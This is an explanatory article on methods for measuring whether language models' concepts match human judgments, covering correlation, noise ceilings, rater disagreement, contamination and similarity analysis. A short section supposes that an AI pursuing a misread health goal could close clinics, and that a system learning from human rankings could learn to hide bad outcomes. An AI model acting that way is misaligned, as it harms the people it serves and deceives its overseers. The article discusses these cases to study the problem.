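# Measuring conceptual alignment between language models and human judgments

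## What conceptual agreement is, and how it differs from shared reference

Conceptual alignment is the degree to which a language model's use or representation of a concept matches that of people. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. To measure this alignment, researchers put the same questions to a model and to people and compare the answers, or they compare people's answers with the numbers inside the model. Most of the methods come from cognitive psychology. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that people have asked the same question about animals and infants.

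A high score on a comparison of model and human judgments is good evidence that the model and the people sort familiar things alike, but much weaker evidence that their words refer to the same things in the world.

### What a concept is

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts" and treat this as uncontroversial, but what kind of thing a concept is remains disputed. Cognitive scientists mostly take it to be a mental representation that a person uses to sort (this is a fish), to infer (so it has gills) and to name (the word is "fish"). Some philosophers distrust the idea of mental representations and hold that a concept is an ability, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Others identify concepts with abstract meanings, which would explain how "George Orwell"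 and "Eric Blair" can name the same man but convey different things.

Someone testing a language model can leave this dispute open, but it affects how to interpret the results. If a concept is an ability, a model that sorts and infers as people do has the concept, whereas if a concept is a representation, the same behavior is only evidence about the model's internal representations.

According to Georges Rey's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use "concept" for internal representations, while logicians tend to use it for "sets of real and possible objects". Such a set is a concept's *extension*, everything the concept applies to, including cases nobody has considered. A fish in an ocean trench that no submarine has reached still belongs to the extension of "fish". Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, pair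 the extension with the *intension*, the characteristic properties that determine whether something belongs to the extension. *Reference* is the relation between a word or concept and what it stands for in the world. "Orwell" refers to a man, and "fish" refers to the animals in its extension.

### Two speakers at the fish market

Ana and Ben shop at the same market, which sells sixty kinds of thing, including cod, herring, eel, squid, crab, seaweed and lemons. When asked whether each one is a fish, both say yes to the same forty and no to the other twenty, so their answers would get the highest possible score on any measure of agreement.

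Ben, however, also counts whales as fish. He has heard that they breathe air and suckle their young, but he goes by their shape and the way they swim. The stalls have never had a whale on them, so the subject has never come up.

In symbols, let M be the set of market items, A the extension of Ana's concept and B the extension of Ben's. Then

A ∩ M = B ∩ M, but A ≠ B,

because B contains every whale there has ever been and A contains none. Agreement on the market items is complete, and the extensions differ by a whole group of animals. Another thousand market days would leave both facts as they are, since the new items would come off the same stalls.

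The cod and the lemon are *ordinary cases*, familiar items on which most human raters give the same answer. If Ana's usage is the human standard, Ben's concept is a *rival concept*, one that gives the human answer on every case tested but a different answer on some other cases. Whether a concept counts as a rival therefore depends on the test. If the test included a whale, Ben's answer would visibly differ from Ana's, and his concept would no longer be a rival.

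If n cases remain untested and each could fall inside or outside the concept, then 2ⁿ different extensions fit the answers already given, and only one of them is correct. Ten untested cases therefore leave 1,023 incorrect extensions, or rivals. Most of these are absurd, such as all fish plus one particular lemon, and neither a person nor a trained network is likely to end up with them. The whale rival, however, is believable. The number of items in a test therefore matters less than which believable rivals the items rule out.

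Some real language models behave like Ben. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, argue that a model probably answers a question like "Is a car a vehicle?" just by recalling patterns in its training text. They also asked questions like "Is an olive a vehicle?" and found models that accepted "words" as a kind of vehicle and as a kind of clothing, which a test limited to cars and buses would not have revealed.

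A more modest Ben might say, on hearing the biology, that he had always meant whatever zoologists call fish. It would then be natural to say that his word had Ana's extension all along and that he held a false belief about whales. People often refer to things they know little about or have wrong beliefs about. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a student named Luke whose only information about the mathematician Peano is false, but who still refers to Peano in his text messages. Agreement and shared reference can therefore each occur without the other. The stubborn Ben agrees with Ana on everything tested but refers to something else, while the modest Ben disagrees with her about whales but refers to the same animals.

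### Four kinds of human data

Researchers rarely walk people round a market. They collect four main kinds of judgment.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people whether a penguin is more similar to a chicken or to a whale. One such answer provides little information, but several hundred, over many items, give the similarity structure of the set, meaning how similar each concept is to every other.

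*Typicality* is how good an example of its category an item is. People rate a goldfish as a more typical fish than an eel, an example that *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) takes from the psychologist Gregory Murphy. They can do so while accepting that both animals are fish, because typicality varies among members of the same category.

*Properties.* Researchers ask what a thing is like. Collected lists of the properties people name, such as "has feathers" for a bird, are called property norms. Marti and colleagues had one group of people name features freely and then had another group rate whether each feature applied, for example whether a penguin is "majestic".

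For moral verdicts, raters read a short description and judge it. For example, they might read that a nurse looked at a neighbor's medical file out of curiosity, then rate how wrong that was. The concept being tested is "wrong" or a narrower one, such as "betrayal" or "harm". Moral concepts may be graded by typicality, as "fish" and "bird" are, with central cases and less typical ones around them. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) treats them this way.

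Only a direct question about membership, such as "Is a whale a fish?", samples the extension itself. The other questions test it indirectly, and they can miss a difference even when they include the animal that Ana and Ben classify differently. If asked whether a shark is more like a whale or a cow, both may well choose the whale, because Ana can see the resemblance as clearly as Ben can without thinking that it makes a whale a fish.

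### Elicited and internal measures

Researchers can measure a model's similarity judgments in two ways. One is an *elicited measure*, which uses the model's answers to questions. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave each of 77 models roughly 35,000 questions about 128 everyday things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. For each question, the model chose which of two items was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to map each model's similarity structure, then compared that map with one made from human answers.

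An *internal measure* uses numbers from inside the model, such as embeddings or activations. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or longer piece of text, with similar meanings represented by vectors that are close together. Older embedding methods give each word one fixed vector. The networks behind today's chatbots compute a new vector each time a word occurs, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". *Activations* are the values of the network's units in each layer as it processes a particular input.

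*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple way to turn activations into a vector for a concept. The experimenters asked the model to tell them about a word, such as "trumpets", and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. They did the same for 100 baseline words and averaged the results. Subtracting that average from the activations for "trumpets" removes what the request would produce with any word and leaves what is specific to trumpets. A researcher can make such vectors for many concepts, calculate how close each pair is, and compare the results with human similarity ratings.

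A measure that uses embeddings can still be elicited rather than internal. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the first three words that came to mind for each of 25 normatively sensitive concepts, 20 times per concept, and turned the replies into embeddings with a separate, much smaller program. The measure is elicited because those embeddings represent Gemini's answers, not its internal states.

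The result also shows how scores can mislead. On 22 of the 25 concepts, Gemini's answers were closer on average to individual people's answers than people's answers were to one another. But the spread of distances among Gemini's own answers was less than a third of the spread among people's, and an answer near the middle of a group is closer to most of the group's answers than they are to each other. Much of Gemini's closeness to people could therefore come simply from giving bland answers.

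Studdiford and colleagues chose elicited answers partly because nobody has a general method for finding which part of a network carries knowledge of meanings across models with different designs, and partly because giving people and models the same task makes the comparison fairer. These answers, though, depend on the wording of the question and on how the developer trained the model to reply. Internal measures avoid some of this, but a human-like pattern in the activations may have no effect on what the model does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that such correspondences are clues and do not guarantee that a model uses the concepts in a human-like way.

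### Why the difference matters for AI

Ben's belief that whales are fish makes no difference while he is shopping. If he were enforcing a ban on catching fish, he would apply it to whaling too.

People give AI systems goals in ordinary words, and a goal such as "keep people healthy" works as intended only if the model's concept of health covers the cases people would count. A model might instead count a person as healthy if they have no diagnosis on record. Where doctors are plentiful and competent, this concept matches the human one on nearly every ordinary case, including the healthy marathon runner and the patient with pneumonia. But a system that pursued it could do very well by closing clinics, because new illnesses would then go undiagnosed. Acting on a goal also changes the world, so it tends to create cases that no test included.

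Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that shared concepts must come before shared values for this reason. One of their examples is an image classifier that had learned to label the snow in the background of wolf photographs "wolf". It classified every snowy picture of a wolf correctly, but only because of the snow. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), treats the problem formally for systems that infer what a person wants from how the person acts. A system that ignores the concepts the person was acting on can draw systematically wrong conclusions about the person's values.

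Demanding a perfect match between concepts would be too strict, since people's concepts don't match perfectly either. *Concept Alignment* acknowledges that "apple" may bring to mind a sweet red fruit for one person and a tart green one for another, yet they can still talk about apples. Concepts used in a goal need to match on the cases that will come up in pursuing it, which are hard to list in advance.

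John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* gives a more general form of the difficulty. People care about things they can only infer, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. Wentworth calls these things latent variables in a person's model of the world, and asks which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to them, if any do. Some probably have a counterpart. "Tree" picks out a pattern that an alien could also discover, because examining one tree helps to predict the next. Others have none, such as the happiness of ghosts, which a person may still care about. If an AI system that is meant to serve someone's values adopts that person's model of the world, it inherits the person's mistakes. If it uses its own model, the things the person cares about may not appear there. Asking the person to rank outcomes does not solve this, because people rank outcomes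 by what they can see of them, and a system that learns from the rankings may learn to hide bad things. The system needs a *pointer*, which is whatever ties a stated goal to the particular concept, inside a model, that the goal was meant to be about.

### Three inferences to keep apart

It takes three separate inferences to conclude from a good test result that a system does what people meant, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

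**From test score to shared concept.** Ana and Ben have different concepts despite their perfect score. A modest test is still usually enough for people, because they tend to make familiar mistakes and examiners write questions to catch those mistakes. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do, since a model that misunderstands them in other ways can pass.

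Suppose two fishmongers on distant coasts both think of a sardine as a small, silver, oily fish, and they sort, describe and make inferences about sardines in the same way. If the waters off each coast hold a different species, their word "sardine" may still refer to different fish. Philosophers disagree about whether reference in such cases is fixed by the pattern of similarities among concepts, the history of the word, or something else. The disagreement matters in practice for language models, because they get most of their information through text.

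**Shared reference and the goals that guide action.** Ben can learn to predict all of Ana's answers, including those about whales, and still enforce the fishing ban by his own judgment. Similarly, a model could have a concept of health that picks out exactly what people mean by the word and use it to answer questions correctly, but act on something else when it carries out a task. Researchers disagree about how much remains to be done once a model understands what people value, but a test of understanding cannot show which concept guides the model's actions.

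## Setting the human standard: whose judgments, and how much agreement is possible

In the fish market example, Ana's usage served as the human standard. In a real test, researchers have to build the standard from the answers of dozens or thousands of people who don't all agree. The same model can score well or poorly depending on who those people were and how the researchers combined their answers.

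### Choosing the people and the materials

"Human judgments" usually come from a fairly narrow group. Marti and colleagues recruited people in the United States through online work platforms. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT models with university students who had rated metaphors in their native language. High agreement with either group is weak evidence that a model shares the concepts of other groups, such as Bolivian farmers.

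People and models should also receive the same material. A photograph of a dog shows a particular breed, while the word "dog" doesn't specify one, so ratings of pictures and words can differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, compared eight language models with two large published sets of word ratings. They left out the ratings of how strongly people associate a word with parts of the body, because the original instructions included pictures and most of the models accepted only text.

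Translation causes similar trouble. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The human participants had responded to German words, but the models got English translations, and the researchers had to drop two items because different German words had the same translation.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide by Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), reports that English instructions sometimes produce more human-like ratings even for words in another language. Anyone who tries several prompts and keeps the best one should score it on words that weren't used to choose it, because otherwise the score will be too high.

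### Correlation

Suppose people rate a hundred words for concreteness from 1 to 5, and a model does the same. The researcher averages the human ratings for each word, which gives two lists of a hundred numbers. A *correlation* expresses how closely two such lists rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). The *Pearson* correlation is

r = cov(x, y) / (s_x · s_y),

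the covariance of the lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, so a model that rates every word exactly one point too high still gets a perfect score. The *Spearman* correlation replaces each rating with its rank and then applies the same formula, so that only the order counts.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ. In the taste and smell ratings that Conde, González and colleagues used, most words sit near the bottom of the scale because few words relate strongly to either sense. The Pearson correlations were considerably higher than the Spearman ones because a few highly rated words dominate the Pearson figure, while the Spearman figure also depends on the order of the many low-rated words. The researchers recommend reporting both. It also helps to compare ratings for single words. People gave "lemon"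 4.45 out of 5 for taste, GPT-4o gave it 4.49, and Google's Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

If the researcher repeated the study with new raters, the average human ratings would shift a little. *Reliability* measures how stable these averages are. To estimate *split-half reliability*, the researcher randomly divides the raters into two halves, averages each half's ratings for every item and correlates the two lists of averages, usually repeating this for many random splits. Because the resulting correlation, r, is based on averages over only half the raters, the researcher uses the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the reliability of averages over all of them.

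The *noise ceiling* is the highest score any model could reach, given how much human raters agree with one another. For correlations, it is the square root of the reliability of the average human ratings. If average ratings from two halves of the raters correlate at 0.60, the full sample has a reliability of (2 × 0.60)/(1 + 0.60) = 0.75. A model that matched every item's true value would then correlate with the human averages at √0.75, or about 0.87.

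More raters raise the ceiling. If one rater has reliability r₁, the average of n raters has reliability

n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁),

which *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning and the brain, uses to work out how many raters a study needs. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives a single-rater reliability of 0.371 for judgments of how fluently people speak a second language. Starting from that value, the formulas give:

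| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The choice of items also affects reliability. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker. Reliability was low for pairs cut from a single recording, even though each pair had about 37 judgments, because nearly everyone gave similar answers on all those pairs and there was little true variation among them. A test of the concept "fish" would have the same problem if every item were obviously a fish.

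Researchers use the term "noise ceiling" for different quantities, which makes scores hard to compare. *VIPBench* uses it for the reliability, 0.705, because that is the largest share of variance (R²) a model can explain. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.84. Chlapanis and colleagues use it for the correlation that two separate groups of raters would reach with each other. Their best model reached only 0.38 against a ceiling of about 0.97, and 0.37 against 0.92 in a second experiment with separately collected norms. These gaps are so large that the choice of definition hardly matters. Without any ceiling, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.38 reflected a poor model or careless raters.

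A model can also legitimately correlate better with one half of a human sample than the other half does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the two halves correlated at 0.35 on differences between ideological groups, while one fine-tuned model correlated with a half at 0.47. This is possible because both halves contain sampling noise and the model's prediction does not. The limit for a model compared with one half is therefore about √0.35, or 0.59, and this model was below it.

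When the data are tables of similarities, researchers often give the ceiling as a range. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the upper bound is the highest score any single table could get on the people in the study. For the lower bound, the researcher builds the best table from everyone's data except one person's, scores it on the person left out, and repeats this for each person. If a model scores within this range, these data can't reveal a flaw in it, but more data might.

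### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in either list pulls a correlation toward zero. Charles Spearman's correction, from 1904, estimates what the correlation would have been without the noise:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(r_xx · r_yy),

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two lists. Suppose a model's ratings correlate with human ratings at 0.60, the human averages have a reliability of 0.90, and the model's ratings, compared across several wordings of the question, have a reliability of 0.80. Then

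0.60 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.60 / √0.72 ≈ 0.71.

The denominator, about 0.85, is the highest observed correlation that can be expected between two lists this noisy. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) also uses this value on its own as a ceiling.

The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated reaction-time experiments with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and a tenth of them exceeded 1, the maximum possible correlation. Word ratings averaged over twenty people are usually far more reliable than those simulated reaction-time measures, but ratings from a quick study with three raters per item may not be.

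Reliabilities are also estimates. In *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, Moss (2026) considers an observed correlation of 0.60 between two scales that each have a reliability of 0.50, with every figure estimated from 100 people. Correcting for unreliability gives a correlation of 1.20. The usual method treats the reliabilities as known and gives a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1. Moss's method accounts for their uncertainty, which lowers the lower limit to 0.84.

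Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two lists are unrelated, as Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) explain in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*. If hurried raters mark short words as more familiar than they are, and the model's ratings have the same bias, the shared error raises the observed correlation and the correction raises it further.

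It is also unclear what reliability means for a language model. At temperature 0, the setting that makes a model pick its most probable answer, it gives nearly the same ratings every time. Mangiaterra and colleagues found their GPT ratings highly stable across separate sessions. Repeating the same question therefore gives a reliability close to 1, but this doesn't measure how much the answers would change if the question were worded differently. It seems safest to report the uncorrected correlation alongside the human ceiling, as *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) does.

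### Agreement on categories

Correlation suits ratings, but for yes-or-no answers and other categories researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the judges agree, and p_e, the agreement expected by chance, is the product of the two judges' shares for each category, summed over the categories. Ana calls 40 of the 60 market items fish. A model that calls everything a fish agrees with her on two thirds of the items. Chance agreement is also two thirds (1 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3), so kappa is 0.

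Kappa can also make a mediocre percentage look better. In *The Grounding Gap*, two of the researchers independently sorted properties that models had listed into four categories and agreed on 68.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.59. Those figures imply that they would have agreed on only about 24% by chance.

### People differ in their concepts

Some disagreement among people reflects real differences, but everything above treats it as noise around one true value. Marti and colleagues gave 1,799 people the similarity questions described earlier, using ten animals for half of them and ten American politicians for the other half. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and compared it with 36 pairs of other items, each shown twice.

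People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. The paper also reports that two randomly chosen people agreed 50% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. These agreement figures are hard to interpret. If a share p of people choose the first of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so the paper must have calculated the 33% some other way.

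The paper's clustering analysis is better evidence. It used a statistical model to group people who answered alike. The model accounted for how often individuals contradicted themselves and was biased toward fewer groups. With samples of up to 100 people per concept, the analysis found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people shared a variant was roughly 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians. People were mostly unaware of these differences, and expected about two thirds of others to agree with them even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

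A second experiment used a different method and gave similar results. A thousand people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician, and the analysis found 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that some of this disagreement may come from different ideas of "graceful".

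People can differ in these ways and still apply a word to the same things. Someone who groups penguins with chickens and someone who groups them with whales may always agree about which animals are penguins.

Differences between raters raise a problem for any test that uses averages. Suppose half the raters always group the penguin with the chicken and the other half always group it with the whale. The average is 0.5, the same as if everyone were undecided, so a model that matched it perfectly would not share any rater's concept. Marti and colleagues cite a 1963 warning by the psychologists Tucker and Messick that the "average person" behind such figures may resemble no actual participant.

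High reliability doesn't rule out a divided population, because both random halves will be divided in the same way. In the study of second-language speech, the average of 80 raters had a reliability of about 0.98, but any two raters correlated with each other at only 0.39. The noise ceiling therefore shows how precisely a study measured the average, but researchers need to examine the individual answers to see whether people share a concept. For judgments about politicians or moral questions, they would do well to publish the whole distribution.

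### The model as one more rater, or as a crowd

There are two ways to compare a model with people who disagree with each other. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) tried both in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. Their data cover 4,407 statements, from "A grain of sand is very small" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up". They had 2,046 Americans rate 50 statements each, or about 23 raters per statement. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked 35 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, the same two questions.

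In the first comparison, the researchers treated each model as one more respondent. A model's *consensus* score was how often it agreed with the human majority, its *awareness* score was how often it correctly predicted that majority, and its overall score was the geometric mean of the two. The researchers compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median human. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. People had a slight advantage because their own votes counted toward the majority, but the researchers report that the results held under a version of the score that addresses this.

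The second comparison treated a model as a whole population. If it answered "yes" with probability 0.9, the researchers counted that as 90% of a simulated crowd agreeing. They then scored each statement by how united the crowd was and how well its members predicted the majority view:

m = √(c × a), with c = 2·|d − 0.5|,

where d is the share who agree with the statement and a is the share who predict the majority correctly. Of 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected others to agree, which gives a score of 0.83. The crowd simulated by GPT-3.5 scored 0.60, because most of it agreed with the statement but only 40% of it expected others to.

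The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43 across all the statements, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. If 0.60 is the plain correlation between halves, comparing the two figures understates how far behind the models were, because the highest correlation a model could reach with the full sample would be about 0.87. The 0.87 is a rough estimate because the absolute value in the formula makes the score behave differently from a simple average.

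Newer models did not always simulate a crowd better. GPT-3.5's crowd correlated with people at 0.33 and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which may fit a single respondent but rarely fit a population. The researchers think that training the models to be good assistants probably caused these extreme probabilities.

Assigning a model different personas does not reliably fix this. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) put the animal and politician questions to open models. In one condition, the prompt told the model it was a person of a given race, gender, age, hometown and occupation. Most of the simulated populations had less conceptual diversity than the human one, and training on human or AI preferences generally reduced it further. The simulated populations also did not show the human pattern of greater diversity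 about politicians than about animals. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### When the answers are in the training data

A language model's training text may include the human ratings it is tested against, a problem researchers call *contamination*. If the text included a list of concreteness ratings, the model can reproduce the ratings for "table" and "freedom" without being able to rate a word that isn't on the list.

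*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Published word norms are also online, so models may have seen them in training too.

The strongest check is to collect new ratings for words that no published set covers. Conde and colleagues recommend this in their guide, and they also recommend using unpublished data from the researcher's own laboratory. Ideally, the same new raters also judge some of the published words. If a model does much worse on the new words than on the published ones, relative to the ceiling for each, it was probably recalling published ratings. Without the shared raters, the model might have done worse only because the new words were harder.

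Other checks for memorized ratings are weaker. Ratings published after a model's training cutoff should not be in its training data, but outsiders often can't verify the cutoff. Searching the training text works only for the few models whose developers release it, and programs that try to detect memorized passages can miss them. A researcher can also reword the scale, for instance by reversing it so that 1 means "very concrete". A model that still gives the published numbers has memorized them, but one whose answers fit the new scale may have recalled the published ratings and converted them.

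A score above the noise ceiling is another warning sign, because it suggests that the model has seen the data. Published averages include the chance errors of the people who took part, and a model is very unlikely to reproduce those errors otherwise.

Studies of machine-generated norms suggest that recall does not fully explain agreement. Mangiaterra and colleagues found that GPT ratings of 687 English and Italian metaphors correlated positively with human ratings, most strongly for how comprehensible the English metaphors were. Those comprehensibility ratings came from the only English study that the researchers did not mark as online before the models' cutoff. However, that study had only 48 metaphors, alongside literal and nonsensical sentences that are easy to tell apart. The GPT ratings also predicted people's response times and brain responses about as well as human ratings did. This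 is a useful further test because a model could match average human ratings and still make errors that matter for predicting behavior.

Uneven results also suggest that models are not just reproducing memorized norms. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* found much better agreement between models and people on features such as concreteness and emotional tone than on how strongly people experience a word through each sense. Both sets of norms had been public for years, so a model that had simply memorized them should have done well on both. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' ratings of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with the human data until the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on a few hundred human examples.

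Fine-tuning a model on human ratings often brings its ratings closer to people's. For word familiarity in English, Conde and colleagues report that it raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.8 to 0.9. This is useful to a psychologist who needs ratings for 50,000 words. But it changes what the score means in a test of conceptual alignment, because the model has been trained on judgments from the people it is supposed to match. A good result may reflect that training rather than the concept the model had before.

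## Comparing similarity judgments

Similarity judgments test how a model relates concepts to each other. A model can rate "freedom" for concreteness just as people do but relate it to other concepts in unusual ways. Similarity judgments also allow comparisons between systems that have only a list of concepts in common, because a table of similarities has the same form whether the numbers come from people's ratings, a chatbot's answers, a network's activations or brain scans.

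### Collecting the judgments and correlating the tables

The researcher first chooses the concepts. A set of n concepts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 concepts make 435 pairs. The 1,854 nameable objects in THINGS, a database of photographs, would make about 1.7 million pairs.

For a small set of items, people can rate every pair, say from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar). A *triplet task* instead shows three items and asks which is the odd one out, or which of two is closer to the third. Picking the odd one out also picks the most similar pair, so someone who chooses the flamingo from a suit, a flamingo and a car, the example in *VICE* (2022), has judged the suit and the car most alike. The answer also depends on which other items are shown. In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) point out that people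 might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table. Given lipstick and a rock, they might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

The researcher then asks the model the same questions, preferably one at a time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. For an internal measure, the researcher instead calculates similarities from the model's vectors, usually using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

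Each set of results goes into a table with one row and one column per concept. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) correlates the two tables. The researcher lists each pair once, leaves out the diagonal (where each concept is compared with itself), puts both lists in the same order and calculates a correlation, often Spearman's. Every concept appears in n − 1 pairs, so the entries are not independent and an ordinary significance test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A safer test is to shuffle the concept names in one table a few thousand times and count how often the resulting correlation is at least as high as the real one.

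Despite its name, RSA measures a model's internal representations only if the table of distances is computed from them. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. They treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector and measured the distances between sentences. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, but its table of distances correlated with theirs at only 0.64. The researchers suggest that similar answers can come from differently organized representations. But the gap may simply come from noise. They averaged the ratings over whole categories of sentences before correlating them, which removes much of the noise, while the distances depend on single sentences.

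### A small example

Take four concepts: robin, penguin, bat (the animal) and hammer. Here are invented similarity ratings for the six pairs.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| robin–bat | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| penguin–bat | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| robin–hammer | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| bat–hammer | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| penguin–hammer | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The model ranks robin–bat first and robin–penguin second, where people do the reverse. The other four ranks match. With no ties, Spearman's correlation is

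ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Two pairs are each off by one rank, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.943.

The one disagreement could matter a great deal, even though a score of 0.943 is close to perfect. People may rate the robin as more similar to the penguin because both are birds, while the model may rate it as more similar to the bat because both fly. A model that instead swapped bat–hammer and penguin–hammer would also score 0.943, but that swap would hardly matter because those two pairs differ by only a tenth of a point.

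Most of the score comes from the hammer. Without it, three pairs remain and ρ falls to 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. Triplets have the same weakness. Four concepts make four triplets, three of which contain the hammer, and in those three both people and the model pick the hammer as the odd one out. The model disagrees with people only about robin, penguin and bat, so it matches them on 75% of triplets. Anyone who reports a similarity score for a mixed set of concepts should therefore report scores within each category too.

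To test whether the model groups by flight, the researcher needs items that separate flying from being a bird, such as an ostrich and a bumblebee. A model that groups by flight should put the robin closer to the bumblebee than to the ostrich. It might still correctly answer that a bumblebee isn't a bird.

### Fitting an embedding to triplets

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) calculated in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* that a complete set of triplets for the 1,854 THINGS objects would take 1.06 billion judgments. They collected 4.70 million from 12,340 people, less than half a percent of the total. They estimated the rest using *sparse positive similarity embedding* (SPoSE), a method from Zheng and colleagues.

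The method gives each object i a vector xᵢ whose entries are all zero or positive. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

S_ij = Σ_f x_if · x_jf.

When people see objects i, j and k, the probability that they judge i and j the most similar pair is

P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)).

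A program then adjusts all the vectors to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σ log P(the pair people chose) − λ · Σ x_if.

The first sum is over all the triplets and grows as the vectors make people's actual choices more probable. The second adds up every entry in every vector, so it penalizes large entries and pushes most entries to zero. The researchers chose the penalty strength, λ, that best predicted choices they had held back from the fitting.

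In the bird example, suppose the vectors have three dimensions, for being an animal, being a bird and flying. (In practice, the fitting produces the dimensions, and researchers name them afterwards.) Let the robin be (1, 1.2, 0.8), the penguin (1, 1.2, 0) and the bat (1, 0, 0.8). The similarities are 2.44 for robin–penguin, 1.64 for robin–bat and 1 for penguin–bat, and the formula predicts that 59% of people will pick the bat as the odd one out, 27% the penguin and 14% the robin. Swapping the weights for being a bird and flying makes the penguin the odd one out for 59%. This would barely affect an RSA score, but someone reading the vectors could see the change.

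Zheng and colleagues fitted a first version of the model to 1.45 million judgments and found 49 dimensions, about 14 of which applied to a typical object. Hebart and colleagues found 66 dimensions using 4.70 million judgments. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for these dimensions, including "animal-related", "food-related", "tubular" and "red". Some describe an object's category and others only its appearance, partly because participants saw unlabeled photographs.

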